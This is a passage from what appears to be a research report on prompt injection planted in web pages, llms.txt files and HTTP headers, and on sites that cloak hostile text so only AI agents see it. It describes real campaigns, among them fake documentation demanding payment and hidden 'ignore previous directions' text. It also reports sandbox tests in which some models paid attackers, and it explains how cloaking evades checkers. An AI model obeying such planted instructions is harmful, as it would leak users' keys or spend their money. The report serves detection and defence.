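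Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used data from its own monitoring instead of a public archive. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), its research team, Unit 42, reports that the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The report doesn't give the number of pages examined, so these shares can't be used to calculate how common the practice is.

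Unit 42 describes an attack with a clear commercial motive. A scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, using tricks such as zero-size text, encoded text and several languages. Some of the text appeared only after a delay, so that scanners that stopped early would miss it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad-checking system.

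Unit 42 found that 37.8% of injections were in plain view, a far higher share than in the larger study by Khodayari and colleagues. One likely reason is that Unit 42's list of hiding places doesn't include response headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found about half of the injections in their study.

### Headers and llms.txt files

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), from the AI security company Signals Corps, looked only at headers. It covered 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers just pointed to a resource such as an llms.txt file. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

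A hostile header can affect a model only if the agent's tool passes it on. In Andrews' tests, Claude models running in Claude Code came across planted headers during everyday tasks and didn't act on them by default. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs.

A week later, Signals Corps published a scan of llms.txt files from 113,457 sites, which found injection attempts on two of them. A larger study, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), covered 584,107 files. Of these, 3,793 contained mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 contained promotion, such as telling the model always to recommend a product. The search flagged ten files as outright injections, but only four were real. One told the model to become a dog and bark. Technically skilled people wrote all four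 on purpose, apparently to make a point.

These two scans give rates of about one in 57,000 sites and one in 146,000 files. Both rates are surprisingly close to one host in 87,000, given how much the methods differ, and they suggest that blatant injections are rare.

An llms.txt file can be dangerous without containing an injection. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 8,265 such files from defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found that 120 of them referred to code packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that would contact their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. None of these companies had tried to deceive an agent, but a stranger could have used their files to do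 so.

### Fake documentation that asks agents to pay

In mid-2026, researchers described two criminal campaigns much closer to the attacks in this report. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* first describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attacker filled the page with keywords so it would rank highly when a developer or an agent searched for help with the library.

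The page's structured data, which search engines use to interpret a site, described a $3 licence key as the way to fix an error and linked to a card payment page. Text positioned off the screen repeated the instruction. The site also had code to send about 0.0012 ETH (the cryptocurrency Ether) to the attacker's wallet and then display a fake key. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the sums might be kept small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

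Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. One of these, a fake running blog that used hidden text to push agents to buy a pair of shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's March report, so the attacker had been active for some months. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. There is no evidence that anyone's agent paid outside a test.

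The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at debank.auction. The site's structured data listed the real debank.com as the publisher. Hidden text told AI systems to ignore their previous directions, rank the site first for searches such as "DeBank Login", and avoid mentioning the word "Auction".

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four paid for the fake licence: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The agent had no spending limit, which made the attack easier. But Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so some of the other 22 might have paid on another attempt.

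The fake DeBank site fooled no model that also had the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the fake page.

Neither campaign is an example of cloaking. Both sites put the hidden text in a page that everyone received, so anyone could have found it in the source code. The fake documentation also showed human visitors the same demand for payment.

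### Text that only agents receive

Researchers can't use Common Crawl's archive to count the sites that show instructions only to agents, because it holds the copy that each server sent to Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study, which would miss a site that sent an injection only to particular AI agents and a harmless page to people and ordinary crawlers. They might have caught some careless cases, since a site that targets every AI crawler it knows of could include CCBot, but they couldn't have told from the archive that people were getting a different page.

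The best clue comes from the header scan, in which Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Of these, 136 had classified CCBot as one. Those servers had done the detection needed to show agents different text, but this doesn't mean they changed the page. Many other servers may classify visitors without reporting it in a header, as a hostile server would.

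Other studies have measured harmless or more open ways of treating agents differently. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports that 3.9% of sites return Markdown to a visitor who asks for it. The figure comes from a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, according to Webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). It doesn't measure whether the Markdown contains different facts or requests from the page people see.

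Refusals are more common, at least among shops. For *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Both programs failed to read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). Among the 35 travel sites, the share was 43%. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) comes closer to the right method because it compares AI-driven crawlers with people browsing, but it examines blocking and tracking scripts and doesn't look for planted instructions.

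Criminals already cloak pages for search engines. Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026) describes malware that used the User-Agent header to identify Googlebot and other crawlers visiting a hacked website and send them gambling spam. To target AI agents, an attacker would mainly have to change the list of crawler names and the text, so a lack of tools can't explain why nobody has reported such an attack.

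Attackers may not need cloaking yet, because few people inspect a page's source code before an agent reads it. Researchers may also have looked mostly where cloaked text wouldn't appear, in which case most known cases would be uncloaked. The lack of reported cloaking attacks is therefore weak evidence that they aren't happening, and the rate of one host in 87,000 is not an upper limit on how common they are.

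## How can anyone check whether a site shows agents something else?

Checking whether a site shows agents different text takes two copies of the same page, so an archive that keeps only one can't reveal it. A paired fetch gets both copies by requesting the same address once as a person's browser and once as an agent, as Schmalbach did with TIME's website. The comparison is difficult because pages on honest sites also change, and hostile servers can recognise the checker.

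### Making a paired fetch

The checker, usually a program, opens the address in an ordinary browser, waits for the scripts to finish, and saves the page. It then requests the address again with the agent's User-Agent and Accept headers. It strips both copies of code, styling and anything that changes with every request, such as security tokens, and compares the remaining text.

The checker should compare several browser fetches with several agent fetches, because some pages vary at random. If a site is testing two headlines and picks one at random for each visit, a single browser fetch and a single agent fetch will differ half the time. With three of each, the chance that every browser fetch gets one headline and every agent fetch gets the other is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. With five of each, it is 0.2%. The checker should clear its cookies between fetches, so that the site doesn't reuse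 its earlier choice, and alternate between browser and agent, so that an edit to the page halfway through doesn't look like cloaking.

The command-line security tool tirith uses a much simpler version, in its source file *cloaking.rs*. It requests a page six times from one machine, once each as Chrome, cURL and four AI or search bots. It raises an alarm if any copy differs from Chrome's by words totalling more than ten characters. Because it makes only one request under each name, a page that changed the day from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" between requests would trigger the alarm. A Markdown version with the same content would also trigger it, because the tool leaves most HTML tags in the text it compares.

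### Scoring the difference

A common way to score similarity is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the human view is "Send the city name to the forecast endpoint" and the agent view is "Send the city name and your key to the forecast endpoint". The human view has seven different words, and the agent view has the same seven plus "and", "your" and "key". The score is 7/10, or 0.7, which is low enough to notice.

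On a full page, the same trick barely changes the score. Suppose a documentation page has 600 different words, and the agent's copy adds a sentence telling the reader to print a secret key and send it to the site. API documentation already uses most of those words, so perhaps three are new, and the score is 600/603, or 0.995. If an honest page rotates its list of related articles and replaces 30 of its 600 words, it scores 570/630, or 0.90. A threshold low enough to allow the change in articles would therefore miss the request for the key.

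Comparing the requests, claims and links in the two copies works better. If both copies tell the reader to install a library and call an endpoint, but only the agent's copy also requests a key, two of the three requests match and the score for requests is 2/3. The checker can also report the extra request without computing a score. Ordinary software can extract links and commands, but matching requests and claims takes a person or a language model, because an honest site may word the same thing differently in each copy. That model will be reading possibly hostile text, so it should have no access to tools or secrets. Claims need checking too, because the inflated CV in SPLX's test contained no instructions and a comparison of requests alone would have missed it.

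To find planted text, a checker has to count the share of the agent view's sentences that also appear in the human view. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured the reverse, the share of the browser copy's sentences and numbers that also appear in a simple download, to find how much of a page the download loses. An agent view that contained the whole human view plus a planted sentence would get a perfect score on that measure.

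### What Google's researchers built in 2016

The best-developed precedent comes from search cloaking. For *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), a team mostly from Google obtained the ten most discussed cloaking packages on underground forums. Prices ranged from $167 to $13,188. The cheaper ones included simple WordPress plugins, and the most elaborate included a modified web server.

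The packages generally looked for crawlers' names and network addresses, and checked whether a visitor had arrived from a search engine. Three came with the same list of 54,166 crawler addresses, which cost $350 a year and was updated by its seller twice a day. A fourth had a list of more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and universities such as MIT. Three packages tested whether the visitor ran scripts. Two showed the real page to the same address only once in 24 hours, and two required the visitor to click through from an earlier page within minutes.

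To get past these checks, the researchers visited every page three times with each of 11 combinations of browser and network, for a total of 33 visits per page. The combinations ranged from a basic program using Googlebot's name on Google's network to Chrome on home and mobile networks. With some combinations, they first opened a Google search page and clicked through to the site, then clicked the largest element there.

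The detector compared the copies' text, HTML structure, images, screenshots, topics and network requests. It also measured how much a page varied between repeat visits by the same combination, then divided the difference between combinations by that variation. For example, if a page varies by 4% between repeat visits and by 5% between Googlebot and a home user, the ratio is only 1.25. If it varies by 0.5% between repeat visits, the same 5% gives a ratio of 10.

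The researchers trained a classifier on 75,079 pages from popular sites, which they assumed didn't cloak, and 19,867 pages from counterfeit luxury shops. It was right 95.5% of the time, but a program that labeled every page as uncloaked would have been right 79% of the time. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of the pages from popular sites and missed 18% of the shop pages. Both error rates may be somewhat too high, because some of the missed shops were offline or didn't cloak, and a few of the popular sites did carry cloaked adverts.

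These figures probably wouldn't carry over to pages aimed at coding agents. The detector's most useful clue was a script that redirected visitors to a different website, found on 41.8% of the counterfeit shops and 0.62% of the other pages. A page can request a key from an agent without redirecting the agent first. Invernizzi and colleagues warn that their approach may miss a cloaked page that adds only a small button or link, and one extra sentence in a page of documentation is a similarly small change.

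### Choosing a disguise for each page

The Google team tried the same 11 disguises on every page. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) describes a system that picks a disguise to suit the page, to find phishing pages that hide from security scanners. The system first makes an ordinary visit and records details of the domain, the server's responses and the HTML. It then looks up similar sites in a database of past visits and gives a language model up to five visits that reached a phishing page and five that failed. The model suggests the browser, country and type of network that the attacker is probably targeting, and the system visits again with those settings.

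The researchers tested PhishParrot on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days in March 2025 and passed the pages it retrieved to three existing phishing detectors. The best detector was right 92.7% of the time with PhishParrot's pages, but only 58.9% of the time with pages from a standard scanner running in a US data centre. PhishParrot's pages raised each detector's accuracy by 32 to 34 percentage points. With the standard scanner, the other two detectors did little better than chance, because many of the pages they received weren't the ones victims saw. PhishParrot used 91 disguises, most often Chrome on Windows with a home connection in Japan.

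Zychlinski suggests using crawlers like PhishParrot to look for pages that target AI agents. The crawler would have to imitate agents instead of people, and it would need examples to learn from. PhishParrot began with 624 successful and 1,223 failed visits, labelled by three security engineers. Hardly anyone has published confirmed cases of hostile text that only agents receive, so a similar database for agents would have few entries.

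### When the two copies match

Fetching a page once as a browser and once under an AI agent's name, and finding no difference, is weak evidence that a site is honest. The server may also check whether the request comes from a network address that the agent uses. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) logged the requests that AI search services sent to two test websites. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers gave their real names and came from one or two cloud networks, so an attacker can send the harmless page to any request that claims to be ChatGPT-User but comes from somewhere else. xAI's fetcher gave the names of ordinary browsers and used more than a thousand networks, so there was no agent name for a checker to copy.

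Copying more of the agent's traits helps, but copying all of them is difficult. Kang and colleagues found that a classifier using request timing, encryption details, headers and behaviour together could distinguish agents, crawlers and people without error. The closest match is the agent itself, running on a spare machine with no real keys and recording everything it receives. Zychlinski also proposes decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to get data it shouldn't have. These could detect a suspicious request without comparing the page to the version people see, but they would have to avoid flagging the many legitimate sites that require a key.

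Even a real agent may not fetch the page each time it is asked. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered questions from one customer using pages they had fetched for another. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. A checker that repeats its question may therefore be testing the same stored copy again. Adding an unused tag to the end of the address avoids this, because the services treat the altered address as a new page. The website-auditing tool described in squirrelscan's *Cloaking* offers a similar option when it compares what Googlebot and ordinary visitors receive. However, the server also receives the tag, and the site might treat it as a sign of a test.

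A site can also vary what it sends from visit to visit. If it sends the hostile text to a random tenth of agents, five agent fetches have a 41% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^5), and a 90% chance takes 22 fetches. If it sends the text only once to each network address, as some of the cloaking packages did with their real pages, repeating the fetch from the same machine won't show the text again.

### When the two copies differ

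Many differences are harmless. Ads change with each visit, shops change prices and languages by country, and sites test new designs on some of their visitors. A Markdown version made in good faith is also meant to differ from the page people see.

The way a checker loads a page can also cause differences. In October 2026, Zhang fetched thousands of pages with both a simple download and a full browser, identifying both as the same Chrome browser. According to automatic labels, 20.9% of the simple downloads that returned a success code lacked the page's main content, though a check of a smaller sample suggested that this figure was somewhat too high. Often the text was missing because a script had to run to add it. In other cases, the server had sent a bot check or an error page. When both copies had real content, 17.3% of the simple downloads still lacked more than a tenth of the browser copy's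 sentences and numbers.

A checker should discard failed fetches before comparing anything. Zhang found that three simple tests identified 86% of the unusable responses, while wrongly rejecting about 6% of the good ones. The tests checked for very short text, a redirect to the home page, and a response that closely resembled what the site returns for an address that doesn't exist.

*Beyond the Landing Page* found differences between machine and human visits to the same pages when it compared which companies' tracking scripts loaded for two AI agents and for 26 volunteers. The agents picked up 82% and 87% of the tracking companies that the volunteers encountered, but about half of the companies in the agents' records did not appear in the volunteers' visits. The study measured trackers, not page text, so these figures can't be used as a false alarm rate for cloaking.

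Much of the difference came from how the agents browsed, not from sites singling them out. The agents stayed on a page for about 25 seconds, while the volunteers stayed for 5 to 7, and one agent often accepted cookies, which made more scripts load. That agent's excess of trackers disappeared when the researchers counted only what it had recorded in the time a volunteer spent on the page. In a fair paired fetch, both visits should therefore last the same time and handle cookie banners the same way.

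Checking only a home page can mislead. On sites where the study's ordinary automated Chromium browser visited at least six pages, it was refused on 0.2% of home pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if hostile sites are rare. In a made-up example, suppose that 10 sites in a million send hostile text to agents, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. If it checked all million sites, it would flag about 10,000 honest sites and 9 or 10 hostile ones.

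| | Sites | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Honest | 999,990 | 1% | about 10,000 |

About 10 of the 10,000 or so alarms would be real, and someone would have to examine every alarm to find them. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one honest site in 105,000.

Running the same test again doesn't necessarily help, because a site that triggers a false alarm with an unusual Markdown version will trigger it again. If the two tests' errors were independent, the second would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 100. The second test therefore has to check something else, such as whether the agent's copy contains an extra request.

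The same detector is much more useful where hostile sites are common. If one suspicious page in ten is hostile, 91% of the alarms will be real (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009)). Hostile sites were common when Invernizzi and colleagues searched for luxury brands, and their system flagged 11.7% of the results as cloaked. If it wrongly flagged honest results at the 0.9% rate from its tests, at most about one in 13 of those alarms was false.

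### Checking a page yourself

A developer worried about one page mainly needs the exact text the agent received. That text should come from the tool that fetched the page, because the agent's account may be incomplete or untrue. Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic's fetch tool for developers returns the exact text it retrieved and the time of retrieval. The services from OpenAI, xAI and Google gave no fetch time in the same tests.

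Anyone who builds an agent can keep a fetch log. A useful entry includes the address requested, the final address after any redirects, the time, and the request and response headers. It also includes both the raw response and the converted text that the model received, since an instruction that is easy to spot in one may be hard to spot in the other. The log should also record whether the tool used a stored copy.

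With a finished product, the developer may be able to send the agent's traffic through a recording proxy, a program that logs what passes between the agent and the web. The proxy usually makes its own encrypted connection to the site, which changes the fingerprint the server receives.

The developer can then open the page in a browser, copy its text, and compare the two versions in a text-comparison program. This works best soon after the agent's visit, before the page changes. Most differences will be in menus and formatting. The important ones are passages that appear only in the agent's copy and contain a request for a key, a command, a link to an unfamiliar site, text addressed to an AI, or a claim that would change the agent's answer. If the texts match, the agent got the same page as the browser on that visit, though the next visit could be different. If they don't, the log preserves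 the evidence even if the server never sends that text again.

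## Should AI agents say what they are?

An AI agent can give its real name when it requests a page, or it can try to pass for a person's browser. If it gives its name, the site's owner can set rules for it, admit or block it, and hold someone responsible for what it does. But a hostile site can also use the name to identify the agent and show it planted text.

Franklin and colleagues raise this problem in *AI Agent Traps*, which identifies six types of web content designed to manipulate agents. Four target a single agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions. The fifth exploits the way many agents react to the same signals, and the sixth uses the agent to manipulate the person supervising it. The paper mostly classifies other people's experiments and describes some of the attacks on groups of agents as hypothetical.

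In older forms of cloaking, a site first has to recognise the visitors it wants to deceive. Franklin and colleagues argue briefly that if agents had to disclose their identity, a site that targets them could skip that step and send each one an attack written for it. They don't estimate how much disclosure would add to the risk.

### What a name is worth to an attacker

Servers can already recognise many agents, so when agents identify themselves, this helps an attacker mostly by removing detection mistakes. In a made-up example, a hostile site gets 1,000 visits, 20 of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. The site would send its hostile text to 18 agents and about 20 people, any of whom might report it. If all the agents identified themselves, the text would reach all 20 agents and no people.

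Agents that run in their owner's ordinary browser gain the most from not saying what they are, because they are the hardest to tell apart from people. ChatGPT Agent and ordinary command-line fetchers have much less to lose by identifying themselves, since websites can usually recognize them already by their encryption fingerprints.

An attacker who knows an agent's name can also choose an injection that works on its particular model. An agent could limit this risk by naming the company behind it but not the product or model. The site would still have someone to complain to.

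### Why site owners want to know

Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves so that it can decide whether to deal with them. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the company argues that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and accept a shop's refusal to take part. Amazon compares them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants.

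Site owners also pay for the traffic. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, though that includes older kinds of bots as well as AI agents. If a site can tell which operator an agent belongs to, it can slow down just the operator whose agents are causing the load. Otherwise it may have to restrict every visitor that looks automated, including agents that make one request for one person.

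Names help against fraud too, if nobody can fake them. A shop that sees a program log in to a customer's account may not know whether the customer or a thief sent it. With a reliable name, the shop would know which company to ask, though the name wouldn't prove that the customer had agreed.

Franklin and colleagues point out an "accountability gap" in the law, which doesn't yet settle how to divide liability among the agent's operator, the model's developer and the website's owner when a hijacked agent commits a financial crime. A record of which agent visited the website wouldn't settle this, but without one it may be hard to find out which companies were involved.

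### How an agent can sign its requests

Anyone can copy a User-Agent header, and network addresses don't reliably identify an agent because cloud companies rent the same ones to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement, usually called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs each request with a cryptographic key. It builds on an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures.

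The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent then adds three headers to each request:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the address where the public key is published.
- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the signature was made, when it expires and which key made it.
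- **Signature** contains the signature itself.

The server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature, which only someone with the private key could have produced. The signature has to cover at least the website's host name or the full address of the page, so a dishonest site can't reuse it to pose as the agent on another site. If it covers only the host name, anyone who gets hold of it can reuse it for any page on that host until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

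A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether a user authorised the visit. A dishonest operator can also publish a key, then move to a new address when sites start blocking the old one. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its list, but servers may keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh their saved copies.

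The signature also gives the agent no information about the page it gets back. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their protocol. That content could be a clean Markdown copy or a request for the user's password, and the server checks the signature the same way in both cases.

Signing could make hostile pages harder to find. A researcher can copy ChatGPT's User-Agent header but can't produce OpenAI's signature. A hostile site could therefore send its planted text only to visitors with a valid signature and send the harmless page to everyone else, including researchers posing as agents. Sites can already do this to some extent by checking network addresses, but a signature is more precise and works wherever the agent connects from.

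Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took over the proposal in August 2026 and published its own draft in September. The group intends it to become a standard, but drafts can change or be dropped. Its two authors, Meunier and Major, work for Cloudflare and Google. Some agents already sign their requests, including ChatGPT Agent, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Meunier and Major allow servers to accept an older form of the Signature-Agent header because deployed software still sends it.

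Signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request doesn't show whether the visitor is a bot, a person or someone trying to hide. But they leave each site to decide how to treat such requests. If most large companies signed, sites might start turning away unsigned agents from small developers.

### The case for blending in

The simplest argument for staying anonymous is that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to an agent acting for that person. Fast Company Middle East describes this as Perplexity's defence of its own agents. If the agent looks like the person's browser, a site can't easily single it out for different text, hostile or otherwise.

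The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, made a related argument to a US appeals court in a brief that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also signed. The brief argued that people should be free to choose their browsing tools, and that a site with the power to forbid an AI browser could also forbid password managers and screen readers. Sites may also have commercial reasons to exclude a tool. Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon, while an outside agent can compare prices across shops.

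The brief was about whether anti-hacking law should apply to such tools, so it doesn't imply that agents should hide what they are. But if agents had to identify themselves, sites could easily refuse them, which could let sites do much of what the brief warned against.

Zychlinski proposes that agents randomise their fingerprints so that sites can't reliably recognise them. This would help against sites that check for known traits, such as ChatGPT Agent's 13 processor cores. But random traits can also reveal an agent if they form a combination that no real browser has. Copying one common browser exactly would probably be safer.

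Even a perfect copy of an ordinary browser wouldn't hide how an agent types, scrolls and moves the mouse, which Wang and colleagues used to detect agents in their tests. If agents began to imitate people's movements, sites could retrain their detectors.

Blending in looks more promising for a coding agent that reads a single page of documentation. It doesn't have to imitate mouse movements and already uses the developer's network address, so if it fetched the page through an ordinary browser, the server would have few signs that it was an agent. The imitation might not need to be perfect either, because a server like Zychlinski's sends the harmless page whenever the signs are unclear.

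If agents didn't say what they are, much of the harm would fall on honest sites. These sites couldn't offer agents a simpler page or openly refuse them, and might respond by making everyone solve more CAPTCHAs.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare said Perplexity first visited sites under its declared name, but changed its User-Agent header and the networks it came from when a site blocked it. Cloudflare also said Perplexity ignored robots.txt files or sometimes didn't fetch them.

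Perplexity said the analysis was technically flawed. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it claimed Cloudflare had blamed it for unrelated traffic, apparently because of a mix-up over an outside service that Perplexity used. It also said its visits came from users' requests and were not stealth crawling. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* argued that AI assistants had blurred the line between a bot and a tool that serves a person's immediate needs.

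Cloudflare and Perplexity disagree about how much of the traffic was Perplexity's and whether fetching a page for a user should count as crawling. Perplexity's argument that it shouldn't would be stronger if sites could tell these fetches from crawling, which is hard when the visitor looks like an ordinary browser. The disguise Cloudflare described didn't work especially well, because Cloudflare's systems still scored the undeclared traffic as coming from a bot.

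### Amazon's case against Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent header that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. A judge barred the assistant from the store in March 2026, but the appeals court soon put that order on hold.

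On 4 August 2026 the appeals court overturned the order. The result depended on how Comet works, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian equivalent.

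The court limited its decision to those laws and did not rule on whether an agent has to identify itself. It also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. The reasoning favours agents that run on the user's own machine over those that contact a site from a company's servers. Local agents are also harder to recognise, so the ruling may encourage companies to build agents that sites can't easily identify.

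Amazon tried again to block Perplexity and lost on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a federal judge dismissed parts of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

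In September Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. A large shop can evidently block an agent that doesn't identify itself, and a well-resourced attacker may be able to recognize one too.

### Does robots.txt apply to an agent with a user waiting?

OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page at a user's request. The file was written for crawlers that visit sites on their own schedule, and people don't expect a browser to check it before opening a page. Publishers can still object that nobody sees their adverts when ChatGPT fetches the page.

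In practice, ChatGPT may comply anyway. When Cloudflare tested it in August 2025, it stopped when a site's robots.txt file disallowed it.

An agent can identify itself in its User-Agent header without promising to obey robots.txt, and the site can still use that header to refuse the request. But a site can't use robots.txt to single out an agent that hides its name, because the file's rules identify crawlers by name.

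### Declared agents and undeclared checks

One compromise is for agents to identify themselves while independent auditors, posing as ordinary browsers, check what people receive at the same addresses.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief gives precedents for this kind of undercover test. ProPublica journalists used software that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

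An auditor checking the pages that websites show to agents would also need the copy the agent received. If the agent signs its requests, the auditor can't get that copy by imitating the agent, so the agent's company would have to hand over its logs or make signed requests for the auditor.

Spot checks would mostly protect later visitors. Suppose auditors check a random 1% of the pages agents read, the site's operator can't tell which visits will be checked, and a check always catches a hostile page. The operator would be caught on the 100th attack, on average. Attacking only one agent in ten would delay discovery but wouldn't change that average, because each attack would still have a 1% chance of being checked. The checks would therefore work well against an operator who wants thousands of victims, but poorly against one who wants a single developer's key.

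Auditors who hide what they are also take a legal risk. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal over the anti-hacking law, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Auditors could face similar claims unless sites or lawmakers allow such checks.

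### Promises from sites

Sites could also promise to give agents and people the same content, even if the format differs. Franklin and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a web standard that would let sites declare which content they intend for AI. The promise would cover cases like TIME's adverts for agents, and might give a deceived user grounds for a complaint.

A criminal could make the same promise and break it. The promise would mainly deter businesses with a reputation or assets to lose, and someone would still have to spot-check whether they kept it.

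### Signed pages

A site could sign its pages, much as agents sign their requests. Meunier and Major specify signed responses only for the lists of public keys, but the same method could cover an ordinary page. The server would compute a digest, a short code that changes if any of the text changes, and sign it along with the host name and the time.

A site's digital signature on a page would show that the text came from the site and that nobody had altered it on the way. It would also give the user lasting evidence. If a site had signed a page asking for a secret key, it couldn't easily claim that the agent had invented the request. But the server could sign one page for people and a different one for agents, and both signatures would be valid.

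To prevent that, the site would have to publish one digest for each address in a public record that both agents and browsers could check. An agent that received a page with a different digest would know the page wasn't the published version. This could work for documentation that is the same for everyone. The site would publish a second digest for the Markdown copy, which people could then open and read. It wouldn't work for pages that change with each visitor, such as a shopping basket. A hostile site could also decline to participate, and agents couldn't reasonably distrust sites for declining until most honest ones had joined.

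## What limits the damage once an agent has read a hostile page?

Suppose a coding agent has received the page from Zychlinski's experiment, which looks like API documentation but requires a secret key before the server will send the rest. The developer loses the key only if four conditions hold: the request reaches the model, the model believes or obeys it, the agent can access the key, and the agent can send the key out. Each defence aims to prevent one or more of these conditions.

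The chance of losing the key is the product of the four probabilities, each taken given that the earlier steps have happened. In a made-up example, the request reaches the model 90% of the time, the model obeys 5% of the time, the key is within reach 80% of the time, and nothing stops data from leaving:

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.6%

A model that obeyed half as often would halve this figure, while removing the key from the machine would reduce it to zero. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes training and classifiers, which affect what an agent tends to do, from limits on its environment, which determine what it can do. Anthropic recommends setting those limits first.

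Some kinds of harm need fewer links. A false summary needs only the first two, so protecting keys would not have helped with SPLX's inflated CV. Deleting files requires access to them but no way to send data out.

### Cleaning up what the agent reads

Claude Code scans fetched pages and other tool results for attempts to hijack the model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a suspicious result still reaches the model, but with a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request. A small, fast model can do the scanning, so the main drawback is some delay. The article gives error rates for Anthropic's check on the agent's actions, but not for this scan.

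A scanner will struggle to catch malicious text that fits its surroundings, such as a request for an API key in API documentation. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested attacks of this kind. Paraphrasing the retrieved text before the agent used it stopped more attacks than scanning it with Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, and didn't make the agents refuse more legitimate work. But there were only 45 runs per condition with Llama Guard, and none of the tasks involved code. A faithful paraphrase of fake API documentation would probably still include the request for the key.

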